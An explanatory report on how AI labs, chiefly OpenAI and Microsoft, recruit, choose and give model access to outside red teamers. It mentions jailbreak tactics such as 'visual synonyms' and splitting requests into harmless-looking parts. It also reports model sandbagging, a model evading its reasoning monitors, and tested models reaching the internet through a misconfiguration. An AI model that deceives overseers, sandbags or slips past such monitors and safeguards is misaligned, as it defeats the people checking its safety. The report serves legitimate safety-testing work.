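# How AI labs organise outside experts to red team frontier models

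## What external red teaming is and how expert networks began

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model or system to find harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Safeguards limit harmful use and can be in the model, such as its refusals, or around it, such as filters and account monitoring. In external red teaming, the testers are not employees of the company that built the model, though they usually collaborate with it. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to test its frontier models (the most capable of their day) since 2022. In 2023 it began recruiting a red-teaming network, a standing pool of vetted experts from which a lab picks testers for particular projects. Microsoft set up its own pool, the External Red Team Alliance, in 2026.

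In *Red Teaming AI Systems*, a talk about her work leading OpenAI's external assessments, Ahmad (2024) traced the term "red teaming" to cybersecurity, where a red team attacks an organisation's computers with its permission. OpenAI still buys that service too. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for an international reporting scheme, names SpecterOps as a partner that simulates attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. Testers of AI models look at more than break-ins, and Ahmad also included ordinary use that goes wrong because an answer is inaccurate or poor.

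The term "red teaming" has never had a precise definition. The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In a footnote to its announcement of the network, OpenAI acknowledged that people had used the term for many kinds of risk assessment, from open-ended discovery of what a model can do to stress tests of its defences. It wanted clearer terminology, partly to avoid false assurances, but kept the familiar term for simplicity.

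### An hour of expert testing

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers in law ask, among other things, whether a new model has become over-confident and whether it invents more citations. Suppose a lab asks a housing lawyer to spend an hour checking an unreleased model for these problems. She is a domain expert, someone with professional or lived knowledge of a field relevant to a risk, and she doesn't need to know how the model works. The lab has sent her instructions that describe the model, the test interface, the areas of most interest and how to write up a finding.

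The instructions are based on a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm to whom, and how. This threat model involves no malicious actor. A tenant facing eviction asks an AI model for help, the AI cites a court decision that does not exist, and the tenant relies on it at a hearing.

The lawyer begins as the tenant would, asking in plain and slightly muddled language how much notice a landlord must give. The answer is correct. She asks for court decisions that support it, looks them up in a legal database, and finds that one of the four is invented. She then tests whether the invented case returns in a fresh conversation or when she asks about a different city, and whether the answers improve once she mentions that she is a lawyer. Finally, she asks the model if it is sure about the case, and the reply confirms it and adds a page number. She considers this worse than the original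 error, because a careful tenant might check the same way.

She spends the last fifteen minutes writing up her findings. A typical record, in the format Ahmad and colleagues describe, contains the prompt, the response, the category of the finding, a risk level on a fixed scale such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Her notes matter because an engineer reading the conversation would see a fluent answer with a plausible citation and might not notice anything wrong.

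Her hour is part of a campaign, OpenAI's word for one scoped red-teaming effort on a model, system or risk area. She worked by hand, whereas in automated red teaming, AI models or scripts generate the attacks and often grade the responses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company using both methods, as well as mixtures in which people write the first examples and a model generates more.

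### What labs want from outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming. One is to discover new risks, which tend to appear when a model gains an ability or a new kind of input and output. A list of known failures is little help in finding these risks. For example, red teamers testing the speech feature of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found cases where it unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

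Another purpose is to stress-test existing safeguards. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found they could get past its defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the banned content instead of naming it. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

Outsiders also add expertise that a lab's staff may lack, such as in regional politics or medicine. Scientists judged how well the o1 models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. Such judgements are hard to delegate, and Ahmad and colleagues expect them to get harder because, as models improve, a person needs to know more to tell whether an answer is dangerous.

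The remaining purpose is independent assessment. The argument is that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues support each of the other purposes with a case from a released model, but they offer none here, and this claim is the weakest of the set. The lab chooses the testers, pays them, decides which version of the model they see and normally binds them with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may reveal. Even an honest, expert tester can have little say over what happens to a finding. OpenAI itself, when it announced its network, called the work a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits. Ahmad and colleagues add that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold labs accountable for the risks that testers discover.

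### How it differs from other testing

Internal red teaming is the same activity carried out by a lab's own staff, who have the advantage of seeing a model first and already knowing its earlier test results. Ahmad and colleagues recommend it early in a campaign, to work out where outsiders should look, and when intellectual property or legal constraints make outside access impractical. External red teaming usually follows internal red teaming. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, its staff tested the raw capabilities, and the company used what they learned to choose the focus for outside testers.

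Different kinds of outside work are harder to separate, and OpenAI has changed how it divides them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) covers third-party assessment, in which outsiders test or review a lab's claims about safety. One of its three forms is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation applies its own methods to a question about a dangerous capability. Before the release of GPT-5, for instance, several organisations examined whether the model could carry out long tasks alone, deceive its overseers or plan laboratory work. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints for these tests, which are versions of a model saved during training.

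In a methodology review, the lab runs the experiments and outsiders check how it ran them. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A malicious actor might retrain it for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI did this kind of retraining itself to see how bad the result could be. Because few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated such an expensive experiment, OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its method. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

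OpenAI's remaining form is expert probing, in which experts try a model on tasks from their own work and rate its capability in a survey. Breaking safeguards is not their main aim. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a computer, a panel of specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones.

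OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which in the 2025 account has the narrower job of stress-testing specific safeguards and supplying data for later evaluations. The distinction is sensible. A refusal is a useful result when testing safeguards, because it shows that the defence held, but it gets in the way of measuring what the model knows, so the helpful-only version removes it.

Still, OpenAI's vocabulary has changed. The 2024 white paper called the scientists who judged o1's experimental protocols red teamers, but a year later OpenAI might well have called them expert probers. Of the four purposes, only stress testing fits the 2025 definition of red teaming comfortably. Work that draws on expertise now counts as probing, and independent assessment is left to outside organisations with their own methods. A fall in the number of "red teamers" across OpenAI's documents from these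 years therefore need not mean that fewer experts took part.

In a bug bounty, the lab publishes a target and pays for what people find, whereas members of a red-teaming network are invited and paid for their time. For years OpenAI's bounty dealt with security flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public one for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Bounties and networks can also overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model past its safeguards on all five biological safety questions. OpenAI invited a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and screened everyone else who applied.

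In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including the principle that labs should have time to fix a problem before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. An embedded assessor is a member of an outside organisation who works inside a lab for a period with access to internal material, which is far more access than the housing lawyer had through her test interface.

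### From invited testers to a standing network

OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments for its 2020 language model, GPT-3, and its programming model, Codex, but it dates its external red teaming from early 2022, when it engaged outside experts to test DALL-E 2. It did the same for GPT-4, released in March 2023, with different priorities that included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that a model might act autonomously or seek power. One finding was that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could hide a message for another to read.

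In these early rounds, OpenAI assembled a group of testers for a particular model as its release approached. Red teaming had gained some political importance by July 2023, when OpenAI and other leading labs committed to invest more in it. In September, OpenAI published an open call for the Red Teaming Network.

OpenAI said it wanted a group of experts to advise on its risk assessment generally, instead of relying on "one-off engagements and selection processes" before each big launch. Its complaints were that outsiders arrived only when a launch was near and that it had to select them again each time. With experts already vetted, it could consult a chemist or a child-safety specialist at any stage of development, including after release. It also promised that members could discuss methods and findings with one another between campaigns, which people hired separately for a single launch would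 have had little chance to do.

The call listed 26 fields, including anthropology and steganography (the hiding of messages), and required no experience with AI. Members would work under an NDA and be paid for the projects they joined. OpenAI would choose members for each project according to fit, with an emphasis on new perspectives. That emphasis is slightly at odds with the case for continuity, because a tester who is never called again is in much the same position as one hired for a single launch. The announcement did not specify the network's size.

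### The network since 2023

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. Around that time, OpenAI updated the page to say there might be further rounds "in the near future". OpenAI does not appear to have announced a second round, and in November 2026 the page still listed applications as closed.

OpenAI kept using the network well after the application deadline. In the addendum on image generation to GPT-4o's system card (the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards), OpenAI (2025) reported that the outside testers came from the network and from Scale AI, a data company. In its April 2025 report under the Hiroshima process, OpenAI wrote that its red teaming relies on the network. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator released that September, also credits testers from the network. They tried to jailbreak the safety systems, and their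 findings led to changes in filters and blocklists.

That card contains the last clear trace of the network. The nearest comparison from 2026 is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a later product of the same kind as the one network members tested in March 2025. It mentions neither the network nor any outside red teamers, and its safety results come from an automated evaluation on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI still reports outside testing for its flagship language models, but in vaguer terms. In the card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, OpenAI credited "expert humans and external testers" with finding gaps in the safeguards. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to "internal and external jailbreak testing" without identifying the external testers, although elsewhere the card names Gray Swan, a company that builds automated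 attack tools, as a testing partner.

The network's present status is unknown. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the programme or published a count of its members. It may have let the network lapse as it turned to specialist organisations and automated attacks, or it may still call on the 2023 members but no longer say so. The vetted list behind the 2026 biology bounty shows that OpenAI keeps a roster of some kind, but it has not said whether the people on it came through the network.

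## Recruiting and choosing the experts

A lab has to decide what to test before it can choose experts. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI's staff rank the areas of risk, write threat models, work out what expertise the testing needs and then assemble a team. The ranking is among the lab's most important choices, because an area that ranks low gets few testers or none.

### From a risk area to a team

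OpenAI's staff make the first ranking of areas to test by considering where the new model is likely to be more capable, which content rules earlier models broke and how people will use the product. They also decide whether an area needs human testers, since a good existing benchmark may be enough. The ranking varies by product. For DALL-E 3, in 2023, OpenAI gave priority to misleading pictures and biased depictions of people.

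Each area then gets some starting questions. Ahmad and colleagues published a table of these for more than a dozen areas, from medicine to AI research. They expect the testers to help reshape the questions. Under politics and elections, they ask how a model might assist political strategy, such as by writing campaign material, choosing which voters to target or forecasting public opinion. To make such a question testable, they suggest spelling out "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what".

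Suppose a new model writes much better Tagalog than its predecessor, and the Philippines is about to hold an election. In one possible threat model, a consultant working for a candidate uses the model to write thousands of messages, each tailored to a small group of the rival's supporters and giving them a false reason not to vote. The lab then needs people who know what a paid professional with a budget and a deadline would try.

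A former campaign strategist would know how to split a targeting plan into requests that look harmless one at a time. An election official would know which false claims about voting rules people tend to believe. The team also needs a native speaker, who can tell whether a message sounds local or translated, and a disinformation researcher, who can judge whether the model offers the consultant anything that cheap human writers do not. One person might fill two of these roles. Someone with experience of jailbreaks would also be useful once the model starts refusing.

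The lab then looks for these people in its pool. Five of the fields in OpenAI's 2023 call for members of its network fit the example: political science, political use, persuasion, misinformation and disinformation, and languages and linguistics. Searching those fields would probably find the researcher and a linguist quickly. The election official is harder to find because her knowledge comes from a job and doesn't correspond to an academic field.

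Ahmad and colleagues also suggest varying a team by education, gender, age, location and language. Age could matter a good deal in the example, because a scare story written for pensioners may look absurd to a 25-year-old tester.

### Open calls

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of what it wanted when it advertised the network. The 26 fields were:

- biology, chemistry and physics
- anthropology, cognitive science, economics, political science, psychology and sociology
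- education, finance, healthcare and law
- computer science, cybersecurity, human-computer interaction, AI alignment, biometrics, privacy and steganography
- child safety, fairness and bias, misinformation and disinformation, persuasion, and political use
- languages and linguistics

OpenAI described the list as open-ended. It wanted members to have demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It also sought people from diverse backgrounds and regions, including traditionally underrepresented groups. It listed technical ability as a criterion but did not require it.

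OpenAI could judge some of these criteria, such as speaking a second language, from a single application, but geographic diversity depends on the whole group. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on who else had applied, and OpenAI was choosing members on a rolling basis, before it had seen all the applications. It is also a little odd that the call sought a passion for AI safety while welcoming people with no experience of AI. A hospital pharmacist who has never thought about AI safety could be excellent at testing medical answers, but she is less likely to see such a call or to feel that it is meant for her.

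In December 2024, OpenAI made a different kind of open call, *Early access for safety testing*. Safety researchers could apply until 10 January 2025 to use its next frontier models for their own work, such as building new evaluations or creating controlled demonstrations of a dangerous capability. The researchers proposed the question to study, which the lab usually does in a red teaming campaign. OpenAI said the scheme did not replace red teaming.

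The main advantage of an open call is that it reaches people the lab has never heard of. But the lab then has more screening to do, because it has to check the credentials of strangers who may later see an unreleased model.

### Invitations and referrals

A lab can avoid much of that screening by approaching people it already knows or its contacts recommend. OpenAI does some of this in biology. Its job advert for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, online in June 2026, lists duties that include identifying outside experts who could help the company see how people might misuse its models, reviewing applications to the biology bounty and inviting "known experts" to strengthen the pool. The job requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

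It makes sense for a specialist to choose the experts, because a recruiter without the background might not be able to tell a microbiologist who has handled dangerous pathogens from one who has only written about them. The weakness of this method is that it misses experts whom nobody involved knows. Biosecurity is a small field, and a specialist who recruits from memory will tend to find people who attended the same conferences and already worry about the same scenarios.

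### Partner organisations and contractors

When a lab works with a partner organisation, it chooses the organisation, which then chooses the people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a survey of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI says that the US and UK government AI safety institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, tested its o3 model. The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, CAISI put together a team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, and had early access to the product before attacking the released version.

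A lab would struggle to assemble such a team from individual applications, and a partner also brings its own methods and equipment. When a partner runs powerful models on its own systems, the lab has to judge the partner's security as carefully as its expertise, which isn't necessary with a lawyer who types into the lab's own interface. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its cybersecurity testing partners, had run hacking exercises that were meant to be isolated from the internet, but that a misconfiguration had let the models reach it.

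Contractors and data vendors, such as Scale AI, supply testing as a service. A vendor can find many people quickly and handles the hiring, which suits work that needs many attempts more than rare knowledge. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared published red-teaming exercises and found drawbacks in using either experts or crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay). The choice of experts can introduce bias, while crowdworkers have little time, computing power or relevant expertise. The paper doesn't offer a mix of testers that avoids both problems, and a lab that can afford both groups will probably want some of each.

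OpenAI also mentions two groups of experts that are not primarily for red teaming, the Global Physician Network and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advise it on mental health and users' well-being. A psychiatrist could therefore influence how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user without joining the Red Teaming Network.

### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026. Siva Kumar (2026), who leads the company's AI Red Team, explained the reasons in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argued that many of the most serious failures of AI systems depend on a specialised field, a language or a region, and that no internal team can cover them all. EXTRA consists of a funding programme for universities and a network of specialists, which have little in common.

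Under the funding programme, Microsoft made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. It set no deliverables and did not tie the money to its products. Some of the labs study how people can attack or manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders.

At least two of the universities have reported gifts of $25,000, one to Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) and one to NYU's Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term risks of highly capable language models (NYU, 2026). If all 18 gifts were this size, Microsoft spent $450,000. That is modest compared with the fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors announced in 2023 for outside research on evaluations and red-teaming techniques.

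The gifts are unrestricted, so a lab that receives one does not have to do any red teaming or use Microsoft's models at all. The best argument for this arrangement is that Microsoft cannot steer the results. Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto professor quoted in Microsoft's announcement, said that partnerships with industry give public researchers access to frontier technology. But Microsoft did not promise access to unreleased models as part of the gifts.

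It is unclear how Microsoft picked the 18 labs. The EXTRA announcement contains no selection criteria and no way to apply. In an older academic programme, described in Microsoft's *Security, Privacy & Cryptography research area*, applicants sent a proposal of up to seven pages with a budget, even though the money was an unrestricted gift. Microsoft already knew at least one of the EXTRA recipients, Emily Tseng, who runs the University of Washington lab. She moved there in spring 2026 from a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. This is not improper, and a funder can better judge a researcher whose work it knows. The $25,000 award is also too small to make a lab dependent on Microsoft. Still, a public selection process would make a programme meant to bring in outside perspectives more convincing.

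The network of specialists is closer to what OpenAI advertised in 2023. Its members take part directly in red teaming, in areas where Microsoft's own staff lack depth. Microsoft wants researchers, practitioners and regional experts who understand particular kinds of attack, languages, cultures or technical fields. In its announcement, Microsoft gave much less detail than OpenAI did. It did not list the fields or criteria, give the number of members, or say whether they are paid.

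Microsoft also recruits outside attackers by hiring them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that the company announced a new offensive security lab at the event where it introduced EXTRA. The lab is led by Team Atlanta, the researchers who won a US government competition in AI cybersecurity in 2025. Hiring an expert gives a company all of her time and much deeper access to her knowledge, but she can no longer serve as an outside tester.

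### How OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training. It approached researchers and people in industry instead of issuing an open call, and more than 50 experts took part. The system card attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists their main fields as fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these areas partly because earlier models had shown problems there and partly because users were increasingly interested in them.

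OpenAI chose people for their previous research or experience in these areas. It acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that members typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how the testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. For example, the group probably had no tester in Jakarta, who might have disagreed with one in Toronto about whether an answer on religion was neutral.

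OpenAI also admitted that its way of finding people probably favoured "the kinds of risks that are top of mind" in academia and AI companies. This bias is harder to fix than the geographical one. Experts chosen because they have published on a recognised risk will naturally look for that risk, but the lab also wants outsiders to find problems that nobody has thought of yet.

The criteria for the 2023 network, published six months after GPT-4's release, seem to address some of these admissions. They include languages, geography and underrepresented groups. OpenAI also accepted experience in place of formal expertise, and a commitment of as little as five hours a year, which would let a working nurse or teacher join. But the call did less to reduce the bias towards familiar risks, because it sought people already passionate about AI safety, who have usually adopted the field's existing concerns.

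### How diverse the testers are

Labs often describe their outside testers as diverse but less often publish numbers. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called its network "extensive" and described its members as a diverse community that included individuals, research institutions and civil society organisations. It gave no figures for the countries or languages represented.

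OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o in 2024, and that together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. About half as many people tested GPT-4. The spread of countries suggests that OpenAI had acted on its earlier self-criticism.

Totals like these can make a group look more diverse than it is, though. In a group of 100 people from 29 countries, as many as 72 could come from the same country. OpenAI counted "geographic backgrounds", which might include someone who was born in Lagos and has spent her career in London. One person can add five languages to the total. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) does name the testers, so readers could look them up.

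A lab also needs testers who combine particular kinds of knowledge. The election example called for a native reader of Tagalog who understands campaigns, and a total of 45 languages doesn't show whether the group included such a person. Pairing each of those 45 languages with each of the 26 fields in OpenAI's call gives 1,170 combinations. No lab will recruit testers for all of them, so it has to choose which matter for a given model, and outsiders can't check that choice from published totals.

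Microsoft's 18 labs, all at universities, are on every continent except Antarctica. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told Microsoft that partnerships of this kind draw attention to local risks, particularly in places with few resources. That seems right, but a professor in Chennai may have more in common with a professor in Seattle than with a shopkeeper in her own city. Geographic spread does little to reduce the bias towards highly educated people that OpenAI noticed in 2023.

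Diversity among GPT-4o's testers had at least one practical benefit. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the testers' recordings included a variety of voices and accents, which helped OpenAI build evaluations of how well the model handled different speakers.

### Conflicts of interest

People who know enough to test a frontier model often have a use for what they learn from it. They may have research interests or businesses of their own, and early access can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. Ahmad and colleagues call this problem "picking early winners" and write that it needs attention, but they do not propose a remedy.

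Early access can give testers a considerable advantage. The earliest GPT-4 testers could have known roughly what the model could do up to seven months before its release. An academic could plan experiments and have a paper nearly ready on release day. A start-up founder might realise that the new model would make her product worthless, and change direction before her rivals did.

A tester who hopes for another invitation, a grant or a job also has some reason to avoid embarrassing the lab. This conflict of interest is probably worse for safety than a head start, which is unfair to competitors but need not distort the findings.

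OpenAI required network members to have "no conflicts of interest" but did not define the phrase or explain how it would check. It also told applicants that membership would not stop them from publishing research or pursuing other opportunities. Read literally, the requirement would exclude most of the people worth recruiting, since cybersecurity experts with no professional stake in AI are now hard to find. OpenAI may have meant only that members should have no conflict with the particular project they were joining.

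Contracts can restrict what testers do with their knowledge. In excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements, outside assessors promise not to use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise" except to do the work. They may use their results for research and teaching but not commercially, and they need OpenAI's approval before they publish. Members of the network may have signed different terms. A ban on using confidential information would deter a founder from copying a feature she had seen. It would be much less effective at stopping her from using what she learned to decide which projects to abandon, because nobody could prove why she abandoned them.

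Other checks rely on disclosure. In one of its bug bounties, Microsoft requires that awards to government and education employees go to their employer, with a letter signed by the employer's ethics officer or a similar official. This at least ensures that someone besides the tester and Microsoft knows about the money. OpenAI's 2026 protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which typically restrict what a person may do for a time after sensitive work.

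A lab can also shrink red teamers' advantage by giving more people early access. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 on real tasks before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). When that many organisations have seen a model, a red teamer's head start is worth much less, although everyone outside the group remains at a disadvantage. Wider access is a poor remedy when the most dangerous capabilities are involved, because each additional person who sees an unprotected model is another possible source of leaks.

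A short declaration before each ordinary red-teaming project would deal with many of the obvious conflicts of interest. Testers would state whom they work for, what they are working on, and whether they have applied to the lab for a job or grant. The lab could then keep an election strategist out of a test of political persuasion while he has a client on the ballot, and still call on him the following year.

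## Which model testers can use, and when

Once a lab has chosen its experts, it has to decide which version of the model to give them. A frontier model changes a lot in the months before release, as the lab trains it to follow instructions, teaches it to refuse some requests and builds filters around it. A prompt that gets a useful answer from an early version might lead to a suspended account a few months later.

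Ahmad and colleagues divide access into four stages, from an early model without safeguards to the product the public uses. The earlier example of a consultant who wants thousands of Tagalog messages to keep a rival's supporters from voting shows how much the stage matters.

### From early model to released product

A tester who plays the consultant with an early model, before the lab has added safeguards, should meet few refusals. She can find out whether the model's Tagalog is good enough to be dangerous while the lab still has time to change its training. But these models have usually had little post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, so they are awkward to use and less capable than the finished version. Clumsy messages at this stage are therefore weak evidence that the released model will write clumsy ones. Early versions are also non-standard, and a lab may need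 to assign engineers to make one available. Findings from this stage become outdated soonest, because so much about the model will change.

When a model has partial safeguards, the tester can see whether it refuses the consultant's request, and whether it still refuses when she splits the request into harmless-looking parts. The lab can use her findings in the next round of training and in the design of its first filters. But she can't tell how the finished system would respond. Her successful attacks may overstate the risk, because a filter that the lab hasn't built yet might block what the model writes. Her results are valid roughly until the next round of training.

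If the lab tests the model after its safeguards are complete but before release, a successful attack exposes a gap in the planned defences that the lab can still close. Ahmad and colleagues note that this version may lack policy enforcement and systems that detect and respond to abuse. That is a serious omission in the election example, because each of the consultant's messages might pass a filter, and the best sign of abuse might be that one account had requested 4,000 of them. Results from this stage apply well to the released model if the lab makes no further changes, and less well if it does.

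The released product is the complete system, with web search, other tools and account monitoring, so a tester can finally learn whether the company would suspend the consultant's account. But by then real consultants have access too. Even these findings go out of date, because companies update their products often. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an old result may understate the risk of an updated system or describe a problem that no longer exists.

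An accurate finding about an early version of a model can be mostly out of date by release. For example, OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to identify private individuals from their voices. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, an early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the deployed version refused in 98%.

### Interfaces and quotas

OpenAI has given testers access through three kinds of interface. One is an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send prompts from their own software. An API is ideal for checking for bias by asking the same question 500 times with a different name each time, but it is much less useful to a hospital pharmacist who doesn't write code.

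Testing through the consumer product takes no technical skill and comes closest to how people will use the model. For example, if a voice assistant responds badly to interruptions, a tester is far more likely to notice by talking to it than by reading transcripts.

A dedicated feedback tool makes findings easier to record and compare. One of OpenAI's tools shows testers several answers to the same prompt side by side and has them answer set questions about each comparison. Ahmad and colleagues note that an interface like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, while one built for labelling data directs testers to specific tasks and produces tidier datasets. A lab that uses only a labelling tool will therefore mostly get answers to questions it has already thought of.

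The number of attempts testers can make also affects what they find. If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. A tester with 10 attempts would probably report that the safeguards held, while one with 100 would probably report that the same model's safeguards failed. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the gap could be wider.

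In automated tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if it withstood every attack within a given budget of attempts. Labs often limit how many requests outside testers can make. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported that outside testers had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced limits, such as a maximum number of requests per minute.

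### Deeper access

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are public or ready for release. When a safety question requires more, it also shares versions and information that the public doesn't see.

Helpful-only models, which don't refuse requests, help testers find out what could happen if the safeguards failed. They are also a better guide to capability than an early model without safeguards, because the lab has post-trained them to answer requests.

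For GPT-5, organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models with and without safeguards. Comparing the results gives some idea of how much protection the safeguards add. If only the model without safeguards gives a dangerous answer, that doesn't mean the released product would be dangerous.

Some organisations also received reasoning traces, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI provided these partly because testers might otherwise miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly when it detects a test. A tester who sees only a wrong answer will probably assume that the model wasn't able to answer correctly, but the trace might show that it found the right answer and then decided to give a different one.

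Reasoning traces may be losing some of their value as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there, so a clean trace from Astra is less reassuring. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection. However, OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the traces, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall.

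Zero data retention means that the lab does not keep the testers' prompts or the model's responses. If a lab stored an assessor's private questions, they could end up in training data, and good results in the next round would mean little. But without logs, the lab can't search for problems that the testers overlooked. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it offers zero data retention on request where technically feasible, which is not always the case for new products. Google DeepMind said it doesn't log outside testers' prompts, but that some testers agree to share them so that it can assess and reduce risks.

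Internal evaluation results help assessors decide where to look. OpenAI shared some before GPT-5's release to show where the model had improved. These results are even more important when assessors review the lab's methods instead of running tests themselves.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI initially shared three things for the review of gpt-oss: an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks it had used to retrain a model for harmful purposes, and transcripts from tests of the retrained model. The transcripts and preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini. These materials were enough for METR to start judging the method, but it did not attempt to assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights.

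An assessor may also want to know which part of a defence is weak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had unusually deep access when it looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could test components individually. It also provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations for safety.

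When a complete system blocks an attack, the tester may learn only that something stopped it. Switching off one layer of protection lets her check whether the next would have blocked the attack too. Otherwise, a system could pass every test because of a single excellent filter and be vulnerable once someone finds a way around it.

### The GPT-4o campaign of 2024

Testers' access can change during a campaign, as it did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The multilingual group of more than 100 testers described earlier focused mainly on the model's new ability to listen and speak.

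| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Inputs and outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | One prompt and one reply |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single and multiple turns |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in and out | Multiple turns |
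| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Multiple turns in real time |

The first group had only ten testers, which makes sense when a model is changing quickly and much of what testers find will soon be obsolete. They could see how the model responded to a single spoken request, but they couldn't build up to a harmful request over several turns or argue with a refusal. Testers could do both in phase 2. In phase 3, OpenAI more than doubled the number of testers and used their results to improve its safeguards further.

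During the first three phases, testers used an internal tool. In the last phase, OpenAI gave them the voice mode in its iPhone app so that they could test the model under realistic conditions, talking to it much as a customer would. They then reviewed and tagged their conversations in the internal tool, which kept the records orderly. However, this meant that testers could not find problems that appeared only in live conversation until the model was nearly finished.

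The phases had 170 places in total, so unless there were far more than 100 testers, many people must have taken part more than once. Someone who had tested an earlier checkpoint could check whether an old problem was gone, and OpenAI asked phase 4 testers to assess comparative performance.

OpenAI had released GPT-4o's text and image features in May, so the campaign continued for weeks after the public began using part of the model. Outside testers were still working on the API in August, when OpenAI published the system card. The four phases therefore did not fall entirely before release, which may be unavoidable when a company launches one model in pieces.

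### GPT-5.5, two years later

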